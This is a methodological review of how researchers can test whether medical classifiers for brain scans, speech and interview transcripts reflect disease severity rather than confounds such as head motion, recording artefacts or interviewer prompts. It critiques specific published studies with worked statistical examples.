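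Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, criticise the common practice of adjusting for every available variable on the assumption that extra ones do no harm. They propose measuring how much confounding bias each set of variables leaves. This measure is useful, but it can't show whether slowness is a symptom. Researchers do better to report the unadjusted correlation first, then adjust for clear nuisances such as site and age, and then show separately how adding debatable variables such as medication or motion changes the result.

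### The partial and full confounder tests

The partial correlation assumes straight-line relationships, and its significance test assumes roughly normal data. Classifier scores often violate both assumptions. Switching to ranks doesn't solve this. In simulations from *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022), partial Spearman correlations produced too many false positives even when the data departed only slightly from normality or linearity. Spisak proposes two tests that make no assumptions about the distribution of the model's output. Both need the target, the prediction and the confound for each person.

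| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it means |
|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | Given the target, the predictions do not depend on the confound | The predictions vary with the confound more than the target can explain, which suggests bias |
| Full confounder test | Given the confound, the predictions do not depend on the target | The confound alone does not explain the link between predictions and target |

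Researchers therefore hope for a high *p*-value on the partial test and a low one on the full test. A high *p*-value on either test does not prove its null hypothesis, so a model that passes the partial test may still have a bias too small to detect in the sample.

If the target is an autism diagnosis and the confound is motion, the partial test works as follows:

1. Estimate how motion depends on diagnosis.
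2. Shuffle the motion values among people many times, in a way that preserves this relationship. If autistic people moved more in the real data, they also do so in each shuffled copy.
3. Compute how well the real motion values explain the predictions, and do the same for each copy. The *p*-value is the share of copies that do at least as well as the real values.

Spisak applied the test to a classifier trained on brain scans from 866 people, 402 of them autistic, at many imaging centres. The centre explained only 1.9% of the variance in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variance in the classifier's predictions, and the test detected clear bias (*p* < .0001). After correction with ComBat, a widely used method for removing scanner differences, the centre still explained 5% of the variance in predictions, and the test still detected bias (*p* = .009). Regressing the centre out of each connection reduced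 this to 0.4%, and the test no longer detected bias. Reporting that sites were "harmonised" is therefore not enough to show that site effects are gone.

Both methods also raised the AUC from .71 to .75. Such an increase can be a sign of confound leakage, but Spisak's classifier was linear, and Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage in linear models.

The test's power depends heavily on sample size. In at least 94% of simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confound that accounted for about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 50 people, it missed a confound three times as large in up to half of simulations.

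Spisak considers the full test less useful in general, but it fits the severity check well. With severity as the target and only patients included, the null hypothesis is that score and severity are unrelated among patients with the same amount of motion. Rejecting it is good evidence that the *measured* motion doesn't explain the correlation, though, as with the partial correlation, motion that a noisy measure missed still could. Two brain-imaging papers, *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026) and *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025), ran both tests, which is better than running either alone.

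The partial test can falsely indicate bias when the target is a diagnosis. Suppose children with more severe autism move more, and a classifier correctly gives them higher scores without using motion. Score and motion will then be correlated among autistic children, and diagnosis is too coarse to account for the correlation. Using a severity scale as the target reduces this problem, but some of it will remain because of error in the scale.

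### Head motion in two Parkinson's studies

Many papers use a simpler check, testing whether the confound correlates significantly with severity and with the predictions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying a whole‐brain connectome‐based model in drug‐naïve Parkinson's disease*, did this for head motion. They scanned 47 patients who had never taken Parkinson's medication, which ruled out drug effects, and predicted each patient's score on the motor part of the UPDRS from connections among 268 brain regions. Their model was trained to predict severity rather than diagnosis, but the check works the same way for a diagnostic classifier.

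Head motion correlated .031 with observed severity and .045 with predicted severity. Wu and colleagues conclude that motion had no significant confounding effect. But with 47 patients, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be significant, and a study this size would fail to detect a true correlation of .25 about 60% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals run from −.26 to .32 for observed severity and from −.24 to .33 for predicted severity.

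Those intervals are wide, but even at the top of both, motion alone could produce a correlation of only about .10 (.32 × .33, by the product rule). The correlation between predicted and observed severity was .845, so a linear effect of motion cannot explain it.

The .845 correlation has a different problem, which is that each patient helped to build the model that predicted their own score. The researchers fitted the final model to all 47 patients, using only connections selected in all 47 rounds of cross-validation. They also chose the selection threshold that gave the highest correlation. When each prediction came from a model built without that patient, the correlation was .528. In a separate group of 115 medicated patients, it was .209 (interval .03 to .38). A motion effect of .10 would be trivial next to .845 but about half of .209. The effect was probably smaller than that, since controlling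 for motion when selecting the connections left the result for medicated patients almost unchanged, at .219.

Wu and colleagues also report that the correlation of .845 fell only to .763 after they adjusted for age, sex, disease duration and Hoehn and Yahr stage. Hoehn and Yahr stage rates how far Parkinson's disease has progressed, so adjusting for it removes part of what the model was meant to predict. When the researchers instead added these four variables to the model, the correlation among medicated patients rose from .209 to .459. Most of the combined model's success in that group seems to have come from the clinical information.

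Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectomes of akinetic‐rigid and tremor within drug‐naïve Parkinson's disease*, repeated the motion check with 78 patients and separate models for two groups of symptoms:

| | Slowness and stiffness | Tremor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted vs. observed severity | .28 | .32 |
| Head motion vs. observed severity | −.078 | −.042 |
| Head motion vs. predicted severity | −.206 | −.128 |

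None of the correlations with motion was significant. But one of them, −.206 (*p* = .071), is not much smaller in magnitude than the model's correlation with severity, and its confidence interval runs from −.41 to .02. Reporting it only as non-significant makes the check sound more reassuring than it is.

Adjusting for motion barely changes the result because motion is only weakly correlated with *observed* slowness and stiffness. The product of the two correlations is .016, and the partial correlation is .27, compared with the original .28. If both correlations were at the far ends of their intervals, the product would be about .12, so motion could explain a large part of the .28 but not all of it. Excluding even a correlation of .10 between motion and severity would require about 385 patients, assuming that the observed correlation was exactly zero.

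### Voice against a baseline of confounds

Researchers can also train a model on the confounds alone and see how much the main input adds. *Re-examining the robustness of voice features in predicting depression* (Pan, Flint and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt at this with speech. The team used recordings of 1,132 Chinese women, 584 of them with recurrent depression, answering the question "When is your birthday?" The baseline model used demographic information, including age, occupation, education and accent. The team tried to match the groups on these variables, but many differences remained.

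In a statistical model of who was depressed, demographic variables accounted for 10.9% of the variation, voice for 35.7%, and both together for 40.0%. On new recordings, classifiers gave these results:

| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | .66 | .76 | .72 | .73 |
| Voice | .72 | .73 | .91 | .81 |
| Both | .73 | .75 | .87 | .81 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that voice is effective in predicting depression and consistently better than demographics. Comparing the two was sensible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of the women in the test set were depressed, so labelling every woman depressed would give an F-measure (F1) of about .79, just below the .81 for voice. The same figures imply a Youden's *J* of about .27 for voice and .29 for demographics. Voice may still have added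 something, because the two inputs together did slightly better than demographics alone on this measure.

The 35.7% is also too high, because the model used 137 variables to summarise the voice recordings and was tested on the same women it was fitted to. Adding these variables to the demographic model improved its fit by 241 on the chi-squared measure, but 137 columns of random numbers would have improved it by about 137 on average. The remaining improvement is too large to be due to chance, so the women's voices did differ between the groups, but by less than the 35.7% suggests.

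Pan and colleagues tested diagnosis rather than severity. Later work has moved towards measuring severity and documenting confounds better. *Detection of Minor and Major Depression through Voice as a Biomarker* (2021) found that voice features were still associated with severity after correction for factors such as age, body mass index and medication. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (2026), which combined patients from two German cohorts, the strongest speech features had absolute partial correlations of about .25 to .37 with scores on a depression questionnaire. That analysis adjusted for site, but age and sex remain possible explanations for the correlations.

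These are serious possibilities because voices carry a lot of information about the speaker. In the 2025 ADHD study, voice features predicted sex with an AUC of .98, and predictions from voice correlated .52 with age and .33 with education. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (2026), a review, describes a study in which sex and personal identity, not depression, dominated the variation in the recordings. Adjustment can't remove the effects of traits that nobody recorded, but comparing each person with themselves over time removes many of them at once.

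### Following the same patients

If researchers record each patient several times, they can ask whether a patient's score rises when that patient gets worse. They first compute each person's average score and average severity, then subtract those averages from the person's individual measurements. The correlation between what remains is the within-person correlation. It can differ completely from the correlation between people, as this invented example shows:

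| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: severity | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Patient A: classifier score | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Patient B: severity | 18 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Patient B: classifier score | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Across all six measurements, score and severity correlate at .89 because Patient B is more ill and has higher scores. But each patient's score falls as their illness gets worse, so the within-person correlation is −1. A classifier that responded to Patient B's accent could produce this pattern.

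With real data, researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model that contains both parts:

score = baseline + *b*₁ × (person's average severity) + *b*₂ × (severity at this visit − person's average severity) + error

The baseline varies from person to person. The coefficient *b*₁ describes differences between people, and *b*₂ describes changes within each person. A mixed-effects model that includes severity as a single variable blends the two, even though it accounts for repeated measurements.

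Many longitudinal papers mix changes within a person over time with stable differences between people. Ikäheimonen, Luong and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Monitoring Symptoms in Diagnosed Depression Using Mobile Phone Data*, collected phone data and fortnightly PHQ-9 scores for up to a year, then pooled all the observations to compute correlations. Because the participants included healthy controls, these correlations also reflect differences between groups. *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* (2024) makes a similar point about a much larger project, which recorded 461 patients every two weeks for 18 months but first reported its results for the cohort as a whole.

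Subtracting each person's average removes the effect of anything that stays the same for that person and affects the score by a constant amount. This includes sex, accent, schooling and, for patients who always attend the same clinic, the site. Subtraction does not remove the effects of medication changes, a new microphone or growing familiarity with the interview. Practice is a particular problem for cognitive scales, since people may do better on a test the second time without being less ill.

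Change scores also contain more noise relative to what they measure. If a scale has a reliability of .80 at each visit and scores at two visits correlate .60, the reliability of the change is (.80 − .60)/(1 − .60) = .50. Within-person correlations will therefore often be lower than correlations between people, even for a good classifier. It helps to study patients whose condition changes a lot. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* (2024) followed patients through sleep deprivation therapy, which can improve depression quickly, and assessed them an average of 32 times each.

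### What recent longitudinal studies found

For *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025), Min, Yeum and colleagues recorded interviews with 92 people with bipolar disorder at up to five visits over a year and rated their depression on the Hamilton scale. They used the 304 recordings to train one model to detect moderate to severe depression and another to detect recurrence from changes in speech between consecutive visits. They defined recurrence as a rise in Hamilton score from below 17 to 17 or more.

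| Task | AUC, speech | AUC, age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Detect moderate to severe depression in a recording | .76 | .54 |
| Detect recurrence from changes in speech | .70 | .55 |

The second result is a fairly direct test of whether a patient's speech changes with their illness, but it is based on only 24 recurrences among 212 pairs of visits. A rough 95% interval for the .70 is .58 to .82, and accounting for patients who contributed several pairs would widen it. At the chosen cut-off, the model detected about half of the recurrences, and roughly 70% of its alarms were false.

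The result was also fragile. The AUC fell to .505, about chance, when Min and colleagues added 44 recordings from people with major depression, and it was .552 when they redefined recurrence as a rise of at least 50% in the Hamilton score. They suggest that speech may change differently in the two disorders, and that the extra recordings made recurrences even rarer in the data. Both explanations are plausible, but a robust signal should not depend so much on the definition of recurrence.

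Age and sex are a weak baseline for detecting change, since neither changes much in a year. Medication would be a much stronger one. Psychiatrists adjusted the patients' drugs at each visit. Min and colleagues note that doctors often raise antipsychotic doses when symptoms worsen, and that these drugs can alter the voice. Min and colleagues controlled for antipsychotic dose when they examined individual acoustic features, but they did not include it in the classifiers' baseline. A classifier that detected the effects of a higher dose could therefore have appeared to detect the recurrence.

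Time is another possible confound. In this study, 62% of participants were moderately or severely depressed at the first visit, but only 23% of those who came to the last. Anything that changed steadily from visit to visit, such as how relaxed people felt with the research nurse, would seem to follow their recovery. Fewer than half of the original participants attended the last visit, so part of the decline may reflect who stayed.

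The same issue affects *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth* (2026), which collected recordings at seven time points. Young people whose depression remitted used fewer words about achievement as the study went on (slope −.15, interval −.28 to −.03). This supports a link with recovery only if the decline was smaller among those whose depression did not remit, because people may run out of things to say about their achievements whether or not they recover.

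Neither study tested a diagnostic classifier. To test one, researchers would train it on people outside the study, then apply it unchanged to the data from every visit. They would record the drug dose and equipment at each visit and include the visit number in the analysis. Recording healthy controls on the same schedule would show how much the score drifts for reasons other than recovery.

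## Testing whether the artefact alone predicts severity

Partial correlations, matching and the confounder tests work only for confounds that someone thought of and measured. Researchers can use an artefact-only model without knowing what the artefact is. They train it on the part of the input that should carry no sign of the illness, such as the silence in a recording, and see what it can predict.

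For a severity check, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model to tell patients from controls using only that part of the input. Use the same people, the same training and test sets and, if possible, the same type of model as for the full classifier.
2. Measure how well its held-out scores separate patients from controls.
3. Among patients only, correlate those scores with the severity scale, and compare the result with the full classifier's correlation.

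An artefact can predict diagnosis without predicting severity. For example, if a clinic used one microphone for every patient and no controls, the microphone would distinguish patients from controls but not mild cases from severe ones. The full classifier's accuracy would then mean little, but a correlation between its score and severity among patients would need another explanation.

If the artefact-only scores track severity as closely as the full classifier's scores do, the full classifier's correlation with severity is no evidence that it uses a meaningful cue, because the artefact alone could produce the same correlation. This result doesn't prove that the classifier uses the artefact.

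The autism study that repeated its analysis on the experimenter's speech included a version of all three steps, and both the accuracy and the correlation with the ADOS-2 fell. Work on dementia and depression has mostly tested whether the artefact predicts diagnosis, rather than severity.

### Silence in dementia recordings

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of speech for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its best-known recordings are of people describing a picture called "Cookie Theft". Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a model on the silence in these recordings. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

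They used one recording per person, found the silent stretches from the transcript timestamps and joined them into a single clip. They then trained wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of speech, on the first 35 seconds of each clip. Joining the stretches hid how long each pause was, which matters because long pauses can be a symptom.

For comparison, they used recordings of Mandarin speakers and two sets called ADReSS and ADReSSo, which the organisers of research competitions had drawn from the Pitt corpus and cleaned. These were the accuracies:

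| Recordings | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after cleaning by Liu and colleagues | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

On the original Pitt recordings, the silence alone gave better results than the full recordings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to background noise that differed between patients and controls. Removing steady noise and adjusting the volume sharply reduced accuracy on the Pitt recordings, which supports their explanation. The same cleaning hardly changed accuracy on the full Mandarin recordings (80.7% afterwards), so it probably had not damaged the speech.

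They treat the 63.1% for cleaned Pitt silence as comparable to the 61.3% for ADReSSo, but the two datasets have different proportions of patients. The Pitt sample came from 168 patients and 99 controls, so labelling everyone a patient would be right about 63% of the time, and the model may have learned nothing from the cleaned silence. ADReSSo has almost equal groups, so the same strategy would be right only 51% of the time. The 95% interval around 61.3% is entirely above that, from about 55% to 68%, so ADReSSo's silence still seems to carry some information about the diagnosis.

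In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the participants' speech alone and then tested it on the interviewers' speech alone. It identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time in the Pitt corpus and 64.1% of the time in the Mandarin recordings. This is more direct evidence than the silence result, because it shows that the model had learned something present in both speakers' audio. That could be the sound of the room, or the way interviewers talk to people with dementia. The room is the more likely explanation for most of the effect, because accuracy was lower in the Mandarin recordings.

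*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) examined ADReSSo more closely and found mean AUCs of up to .66 from the non-speech parts of the recordings. It traced part of this to file compression. Sixteen of the 77 control recordings had a constant bit rate (the amount of data stored per second), while all the patients' recordings had a variable one, and the two kinds of file had different levels of background noise. A model that detected bit rate perfectly and nothing else would reach an AUC of about .60, because it could identify those 16 controls but would have to guess about everyone else. Something besides bit rate therefore probably contributed to the .66.

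The same study found mean AUCs of up to .75 in recordings of 39 Spanish speakers from Chile. Of the 21 patients' recordings, 16 had a low sampling rate of 11,025 measurements per second, compared with 2 of the 18 controls'. Labelling everyone with the low rate a patient and everyone else a control would be right for 32 of the 39 people. The researchers converted every file to the low rate before training, but the files originally recorded at that rate probably came from a particular device, which leaves other traces. Ten of the controls' recordings also used a codec (a method of compressing audio) that none of the patients' recordings used.

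Evening out the loudness and then reducing noise brought the Spanish results closer to chance. On ADReSSo, no cleaning method helped consistently, and noise reduction raised the AUC for one type of feature.

Researchers studying dysarthria, a disorder of the movements used in speaking, had already encountered this problem. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) tested seven classifiers on recordings of 15 people with cerebral palsy and 13 controls. All seven were more accurate on the non-speech parts of the recordings than on the speech, and one was 81% accurate on speech but 100% accurate on non-speech. The database's creators had intended it for developing speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can be an advantage.

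### The interviewer's questions

A transcript excludes room noise but may include the interviewer's words. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, a human operator in another room controls the interviewer, Ellie, an animated character with 191 set prompts. In the paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect depression from either the participant's words or Ellie's. They used Longformer, a language model suited to long texts, and a graph network that ignores word order.

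On the 35 development interviews, Longformer reached an F1 of .72 from the participants' words and .84 from Ellie's. The graph network reached .85 and .88, respectively. Each figure is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for depressed and healthy people. Most of the information came from the later part of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. The second half of Ellie's prompts alone gave .84, compared with .60 for the first half.

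Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, extended the comparison to two more collections. ANDROIDS has interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. E-DAIC adds interviews by a fully automatic Ellie to those in DAIC-WOZ. These are the F1 results for Longformer:

| Interviews | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
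|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | .79 | .98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | .71 | .73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | .68 | .53 |
| E-DAIC, development set | .67 | .65 |
| E-DAIC, test set | .40 | .56 |

The ANDROIDS result is surprising because the interviewers were told to say very little. A graph network trained on their words relied on questions about family, work and the past week, so perhaps the interviewers questioned depressed people differently.

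Transcription errors may also have contributed. Watawana and colleagues cut the interviewers' clips from the gaps between the participants' turns and transcribed them with software. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the transcript has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!", a spurious phrase that such software sometimes produces when the audio is nearly silent. If these errors depend on background noise, even a transcript can contain an acoustic artefact.

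On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the interviewer-only Longformer did worse than the participant-only one. The graph network still did slightly better with Ellie's words than with the participants' (.62 versus .59), but both scores were far below those on the development set (.88 and .85). The researchers had used the development set to choose the best configuration, and choosing among several configurations with only 35 interviews can inflate the results considerably. So there is little reason to believe that Ellie's words are *more* informative than the participants'.

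The E-DAIC test result doesn't show this either. Of the 56 people in the test set, 21 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so labelling everyone healthy would give an F1 of about .38. The participant-only Longformer's .40 is barely higher, which means that the model failed. The participants' words were still informative, because Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, reached an AUC of .89 on the same test set with a model that relied almost entirely on them. An artefact-only model should therefore be compared with a full model that works.

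Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, used language models without training them on the depression labels, so they could not learn this particular script. Given only Ellie's side of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, 11 models had a median AUC of .59 for detecting a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. Lin had predicted that it would exceed .60. Ellie's questions apparently carry a little information even for a model that hasn't learned which ones to look for.

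### From diagnosis to severity

Watawana and colleagues found that the interviewer-only graph network focused on questions about how people cope, whether they still go to therapy and whether they find it useful, in both DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. These questions may be related to severity as well as diagnosis. Ellie, the interviewer, asks follow-up questions when a participant mentions a diagnosis or a problem, and severely ill people are probably more likely than mildly ill people to have sought treatment.

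Suppose that half of the people with PHQ-8 scores of 10 to 14 get the therapy questions, compared with three-quarters of those who score 15 or more. If the two groups are equally large, getting the questions correlates .26 with being in the more severe group. A model that detected only those questions would pass a lenient severity check.

The relationship could also be weaker or reversed. The PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks, but people may talk about therapy that began years ago. Someone whom therapy has helped may get all the follow-up questions and still have a low score.

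No published study seems to have correlated an artefact-only model's score with the MMSE or the PHQ-8 among patients, but there are hints that such a correlation could be substantial. Lima and colleagues found that the participant's share of the talk correlated .53 with the MMSE. In *SIGMA*, Tang and colleagues predicted PHQ-8 totals in E-DAIC using only the number of times the participant spoke.

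They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which reaches 1 only when the predictions equal the true scores. The CCC was .141 on the test set and .144 on the development set. This sounds negligible, but the CCC penalises predictions that vary too little, as the predictions of a weak model do. For a straight line fitted by least squares, and people similar to those it was fitted to, the relationship with Pearson's correlation is:

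CCC = 2*r*² / (1 + *r*²)

A CCC of .141 then corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about .28. This is only approximate, because the E-DAIC test set had higher and more varied scores than the training set. The correlation also pools people with and without depression.

Some models had picked up interview length by accident. Researchers often add zeros to the end of shorter interviews so that all the inputs are equally long. A network that processes the sequence backwards starts with these zeros, and its output can depend on how many there are. In Tang and colleagues' tests, models given only audio or only video reached a CCC of about .2 when they processed the zeros, and .002 and .016 when they did not. Without this comparison, researchers could easily have presented the .2 as evidence that the voice or face reflects severity.

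Length can't explain the success of the main *SIGMA* model. The model's predictions correlated .78 with the PHQ-8, but by the product rule, length could account for a correlation of at most .28.

### How to run the severity test

The dementia recordings are the easiest place to start because they already have MMSE scores. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020) introduced the ADReSS challenge, and *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (2021) introduced ADReSSo. In both challenges, competitors had to predict MMSE scores.

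The ADReSS organisers' models had typical errors of 6.14 points using acoustic features and 5.21 using language. A silence-only model could be compared with these figures, but they pool patients and controls, and the relevant comparison is among patients only.

Researchers could train a full model and a silence-only model on the ADReSSo diagnoses and correlate each model's held-out scores with the MMSE among the 122 patients. This is worth doing with both the cleaned recordings and the originals, which the organisers have supplied on request.

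The test should use the same short duration of silence from every person. When Liu and colleagues required 35 seconds, only 65 of the 293 Mandarin recordings remained, probably because most speakers hadn't paused for that long in total. Requiring a lot of silence could exclude the patients who pause least, who may also be the least ill, and so narrow the range of severity.

With 122 patients, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −.18 to .18. A null result would therefore rule out a strong link between silence and severity, but not a weak one.

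Training a second silence-only model directly on the patients' MMSE scores would also help, because a model trained on diagnosis may miss an artefact that varies only among patients. The full classifier, also trained on diagnosis, is unlikely to learn such an artefact either, so the silence-only model trained on diagnosis remains the fairer comparison. But if even the model trained on MMSE scores cannot predict severity, that is more reassuring than the same result from the model trained on diagnosis.

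The equivalent for depression is to train one model on Ellie's words and another on the participant's. E-DAIC has no separate diagnosis of depression, so "patients" must mean people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, which also supplies the severity scores. Lin's counts imply that 86 of the 275 participants meet this threshold, 43 with scores from 10 to 14 and 43 with scores of 15 or more.

Human operators chose Ellie's prompts in 189 of the interviews and software chose them in the other 86, so researchers should also compute the correlations separately for each kind. ANDROIDS would need new severity ratings because its labels are diagnoses.

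The two correlations come from the same people, so researchers should estimate the difference between them directly, for example by bootstrapping. With 86 people, if the two models' scores correlate .5 with each other, the 95% interval around the difference will extend roughly .2 either way, so a participant-only correlation of .40 would barely be distinguishable from an interviewer-only correlation of .20. Failing to find a difference in a sample this small would not show that the artefact explains everything.

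The artefact-only score can also serve as the confound in a partial correlation. Suppose the full score correlates .40 with severity, the silence-only score correlates .30 with it, and the two scores correlate .60 with each other. The partial correlation is:

(.40 − .60 × .30) / √((1 − .60²)(1 − .30²)) = .22/.76 = about .29

This suggests that the full model has detected something the silence-only model did not. But if the silence-only model detects the artefact imperfectly, some of the artefact's effect will remain in the .29, as with any badly measured confound.

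### What the test can miss

Even if a model given only the silences performs at chance, the speech may still contain recording artefacts. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems* warns that recording differences may show more strongly in speech than in the silences. A microphone that muffles high sounds changes a voice a great deal but may hardly change the sound of a quiet room, and a room produces an echo only when there is a sound to reflect.

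The interviewer's audio can help test this because it passes through the same room and equipment as the participant's. DAIC-WOZ would suit the test especially well because Ellie, its virtual interviewer, repeats the same prompts in the same voice. If a model could predict a participant's PHQ-8 score from the sound of one prompt that everyone received, the recording conditions would be the obvious explanation.

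Silence can also contain real signs of illness. Many people with Parkinson's disease speak softly. If software raises the volume of quiet recordings, it also raises the background noise, so a silence-only model could predict severity from a real symptom. Researchers can check this by repeating the test on audio without volume adjustment. Detection software may also wrongly label faint speech or heavy breathing as silence. In the Spanish recordings, people had marked the speech by hand, and the results for the remaining audio were similar, so stray speech was probably not the main cause there.

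The interviewer's words are a less clean artefact than silence because they depend on the patient's answers. Burdisso and colleagues point out that a "yes" about a past diagnosis led Ellie to ask more specific questions, so a list of Ellie's questions partly records what the participant said. An interviewer-only score that rose with severity might therefore reflect the illness quite accurately. That result would still undermine a claim that the full model detects depressed *language*, and the model might fail with an interviewer who asked different questions. A stricter test would use only the prompts that came before any mention of mental health.

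Deleting the interviewer's words from the transcript doesn't fully remove their influence, since people talk about what they are asked. In *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), Lin scored each answer in DAIC-WOZ by its similarity to items from questionnaires on depression and post-traumatic stress. The question accounted for a median of 11.0% of the variance in these scores, compared with 3.9% for the person answering.

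The average scores of all 189 participants correlated .54 with the PHQ-8 when the scoring method also considered whether the speaker affirmed or denied a symptom. Adjusting for how much participants said and how much they talked about the questionnaires' topics reduced the correlation only to .52, so neither explains much of it.

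## Tracing the correlation to particular symptoms and cues

A classifier score and a severity total are both single numbers, so even a strong correlation between them does not show which symptom, or which part of the input, produced it. A speech classifier whose score correlates .40 with the Hamilton scale might be responding to slow speech, talk of guilt or background noise on one ward. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by comparing the score with scales for other conditions, matching parts of the model to particular symptoms, or removing a suspected cue and checking whether the correlation changes.

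### Comparing the target scale with other scales

The discriminant check that Campbell and Fiske called for involves giving both scales to the same patients and directly testing whether the classifier score's correlations with them differ. Suppose that among 100 depressed patients the score correlates .40 with a depression scale and .35 with an anxiety scale, and that the two scales correlate .60 with each other. The 95% interval around the difference of .05 runs from about −.11 to .21, so there is no good evidence that the score follows depression more closely than anxiety. It would take about 1,000 patients for a difference of .05 to reach significance, and about 70 for a difference of .20.

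An unreliable comparison scale can make a score look more specific than it is. If the score's true correlation with both depression and anxiety is .40, but the depression scale has a reliability of .90 and the anxiety scale only .60, the observed correlations will be about .38 and .31. Researchers who claim specificity should therefore report the reliability of both scales.

A more demanding test uses people with a different diagnosis. Many people with schizophrenia are also depressed, some much more than others. If a depression classifier detects depression, its score should rise with their depression ratings and not with the severity of their hallucinations. This test requires one of the rare datasets in which everyone has completed the same scales, whatever their diagnosis.

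### Three conditions in one test

*Automated voice- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting* (Hansen, Rocca and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to test specificity in speech. The study combined earlier recordings of 420 Danish adults: 67 with major depression, 106 with schizophrenia, 46 with autism and 201 matched controls. Everyone described short videos of moving triangles, in similar rooms and with similar microphones.

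The researchers trained some models to tell one diagnosis from its matched controls and others to choose among the three diagnoses and "control". The table gives the range of F1 scores among the best models. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Condition | Against matched controls | Among all groups | Best score expected from the change of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | .54–.75 | .35–.44 | .50 |
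| Depression | .67–.92 | .57–.75 | .79 |
| Schizophrenia | .71–.83 | .15–.66 | .62 |

Hansen and colleagues suggest that models trained on one diagnosis may learn markers that separate patients in general from healthy people. For example, both depression and schizophrenia can flatten the pitch of the voice, and anxiety, which is common in all three conditions, may also be audible. Or the models may have learned signs of age or education that help only within a matched sample. Slow speech and simple sentences occur in people with schizophrenia, but also in older people.

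The fall in F1 is weak evidence for either explanation, though both are plausible. The test set had six people with each diagnosis and six matched controls per diagnosis. In the simpler task, a model had to pick out six patients from 12 people, and in the harder one it had to pick out the same six from 36. The harder task has five times as many people without the diagnosis, so F1 falls even if the model classifies people with and without it as accurately as before. A model that correctly classifies 80% of each group would drop from .80 to .57. The last column applies this reasoning to the best score for each condition, and the results are close to what the researchers observed.

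This doesn't show that the markers *are* specific, since six patients per condition is far too few. A more informative measure would be how often a depression model flags people with schizophrenia compared with healthy controls. If it flags both groups equally rarely, the change in F1 only reflects how the score is calculated.

The errors of the best models are also hard to interpret. A model that relies on markers of illness in general should confuse one disorder with another. The best text model did label too many people as having depression or schizophrenia, but the best voice model labelled too many people healthy. Performance fell least for depression, possibly because participants with depression were about seven years older on average than the rest, so a model that recognised older speakers would have had fewer groups to choose from.

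Severity data could have helped, but no scale covered everyone because the depression study had used the Hamilton scale and the autism study the ADOS. Hansen and colleagues note that they could not test their explanations directly because they did not have anxiety and depression scores for all participants. They found no clear link between severity and misclassification, though again with very few patients.

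They recommend predicting symptoms instead of diagnoses. In *Voice and speech patterns reveal psychiatric symptoms, but possibly not diagnoses*, Aarhus University's announcement of the study, last author Riccardo Fusaroli similarly sees more potential in identifying possible symptoms than in diagnosing directly. This fits the severity check well, because a cue can be real without being specific to one diagnosis. A flat voice, for example, is a symptom in both depression and schizophrenia. Conversely, Ellie's questions about therapy might correlate more strongly with depression than with any other condition and still be a spurious cue.

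### Matching an X-ray to regional scores

Some severity scales grade parts of the body separately, so researchers can check whether a model responds to the right place. The BrixIA score for COVID-19 divides each lung into three regions and grades each from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 18. In *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict only the total. They then used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the output, to see whether the network had picked up the regional differences.

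Their method adds noise to the network's internal features and searches for the smallest set of places that must stay free of noise for the prediction to hold. Those places receive high attribution. The researchers made a severity map by giving every pixel the grade of its region, then correlated it with the attribution map. Two versions of the method gave correlations of .48 and .44, compared with .0004 for random maps. They conclude that the network had implicitly learned the severity of each region.

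Random maps are too easy to beat for this comparison to support that conclusion. If pixels outside the lungs counted as zero, any map that highlighted the lungs would correlate well with the severity map. Suppose the lungs fill 30% of the image and the four grades are equally common. A map that marked both lungs evenly, with no information about which region was worse, would correlate about .75 with the severity map. The network may have learned regional severity, but a correlation of .48, compared with zero for random maps, doesn't establish it.

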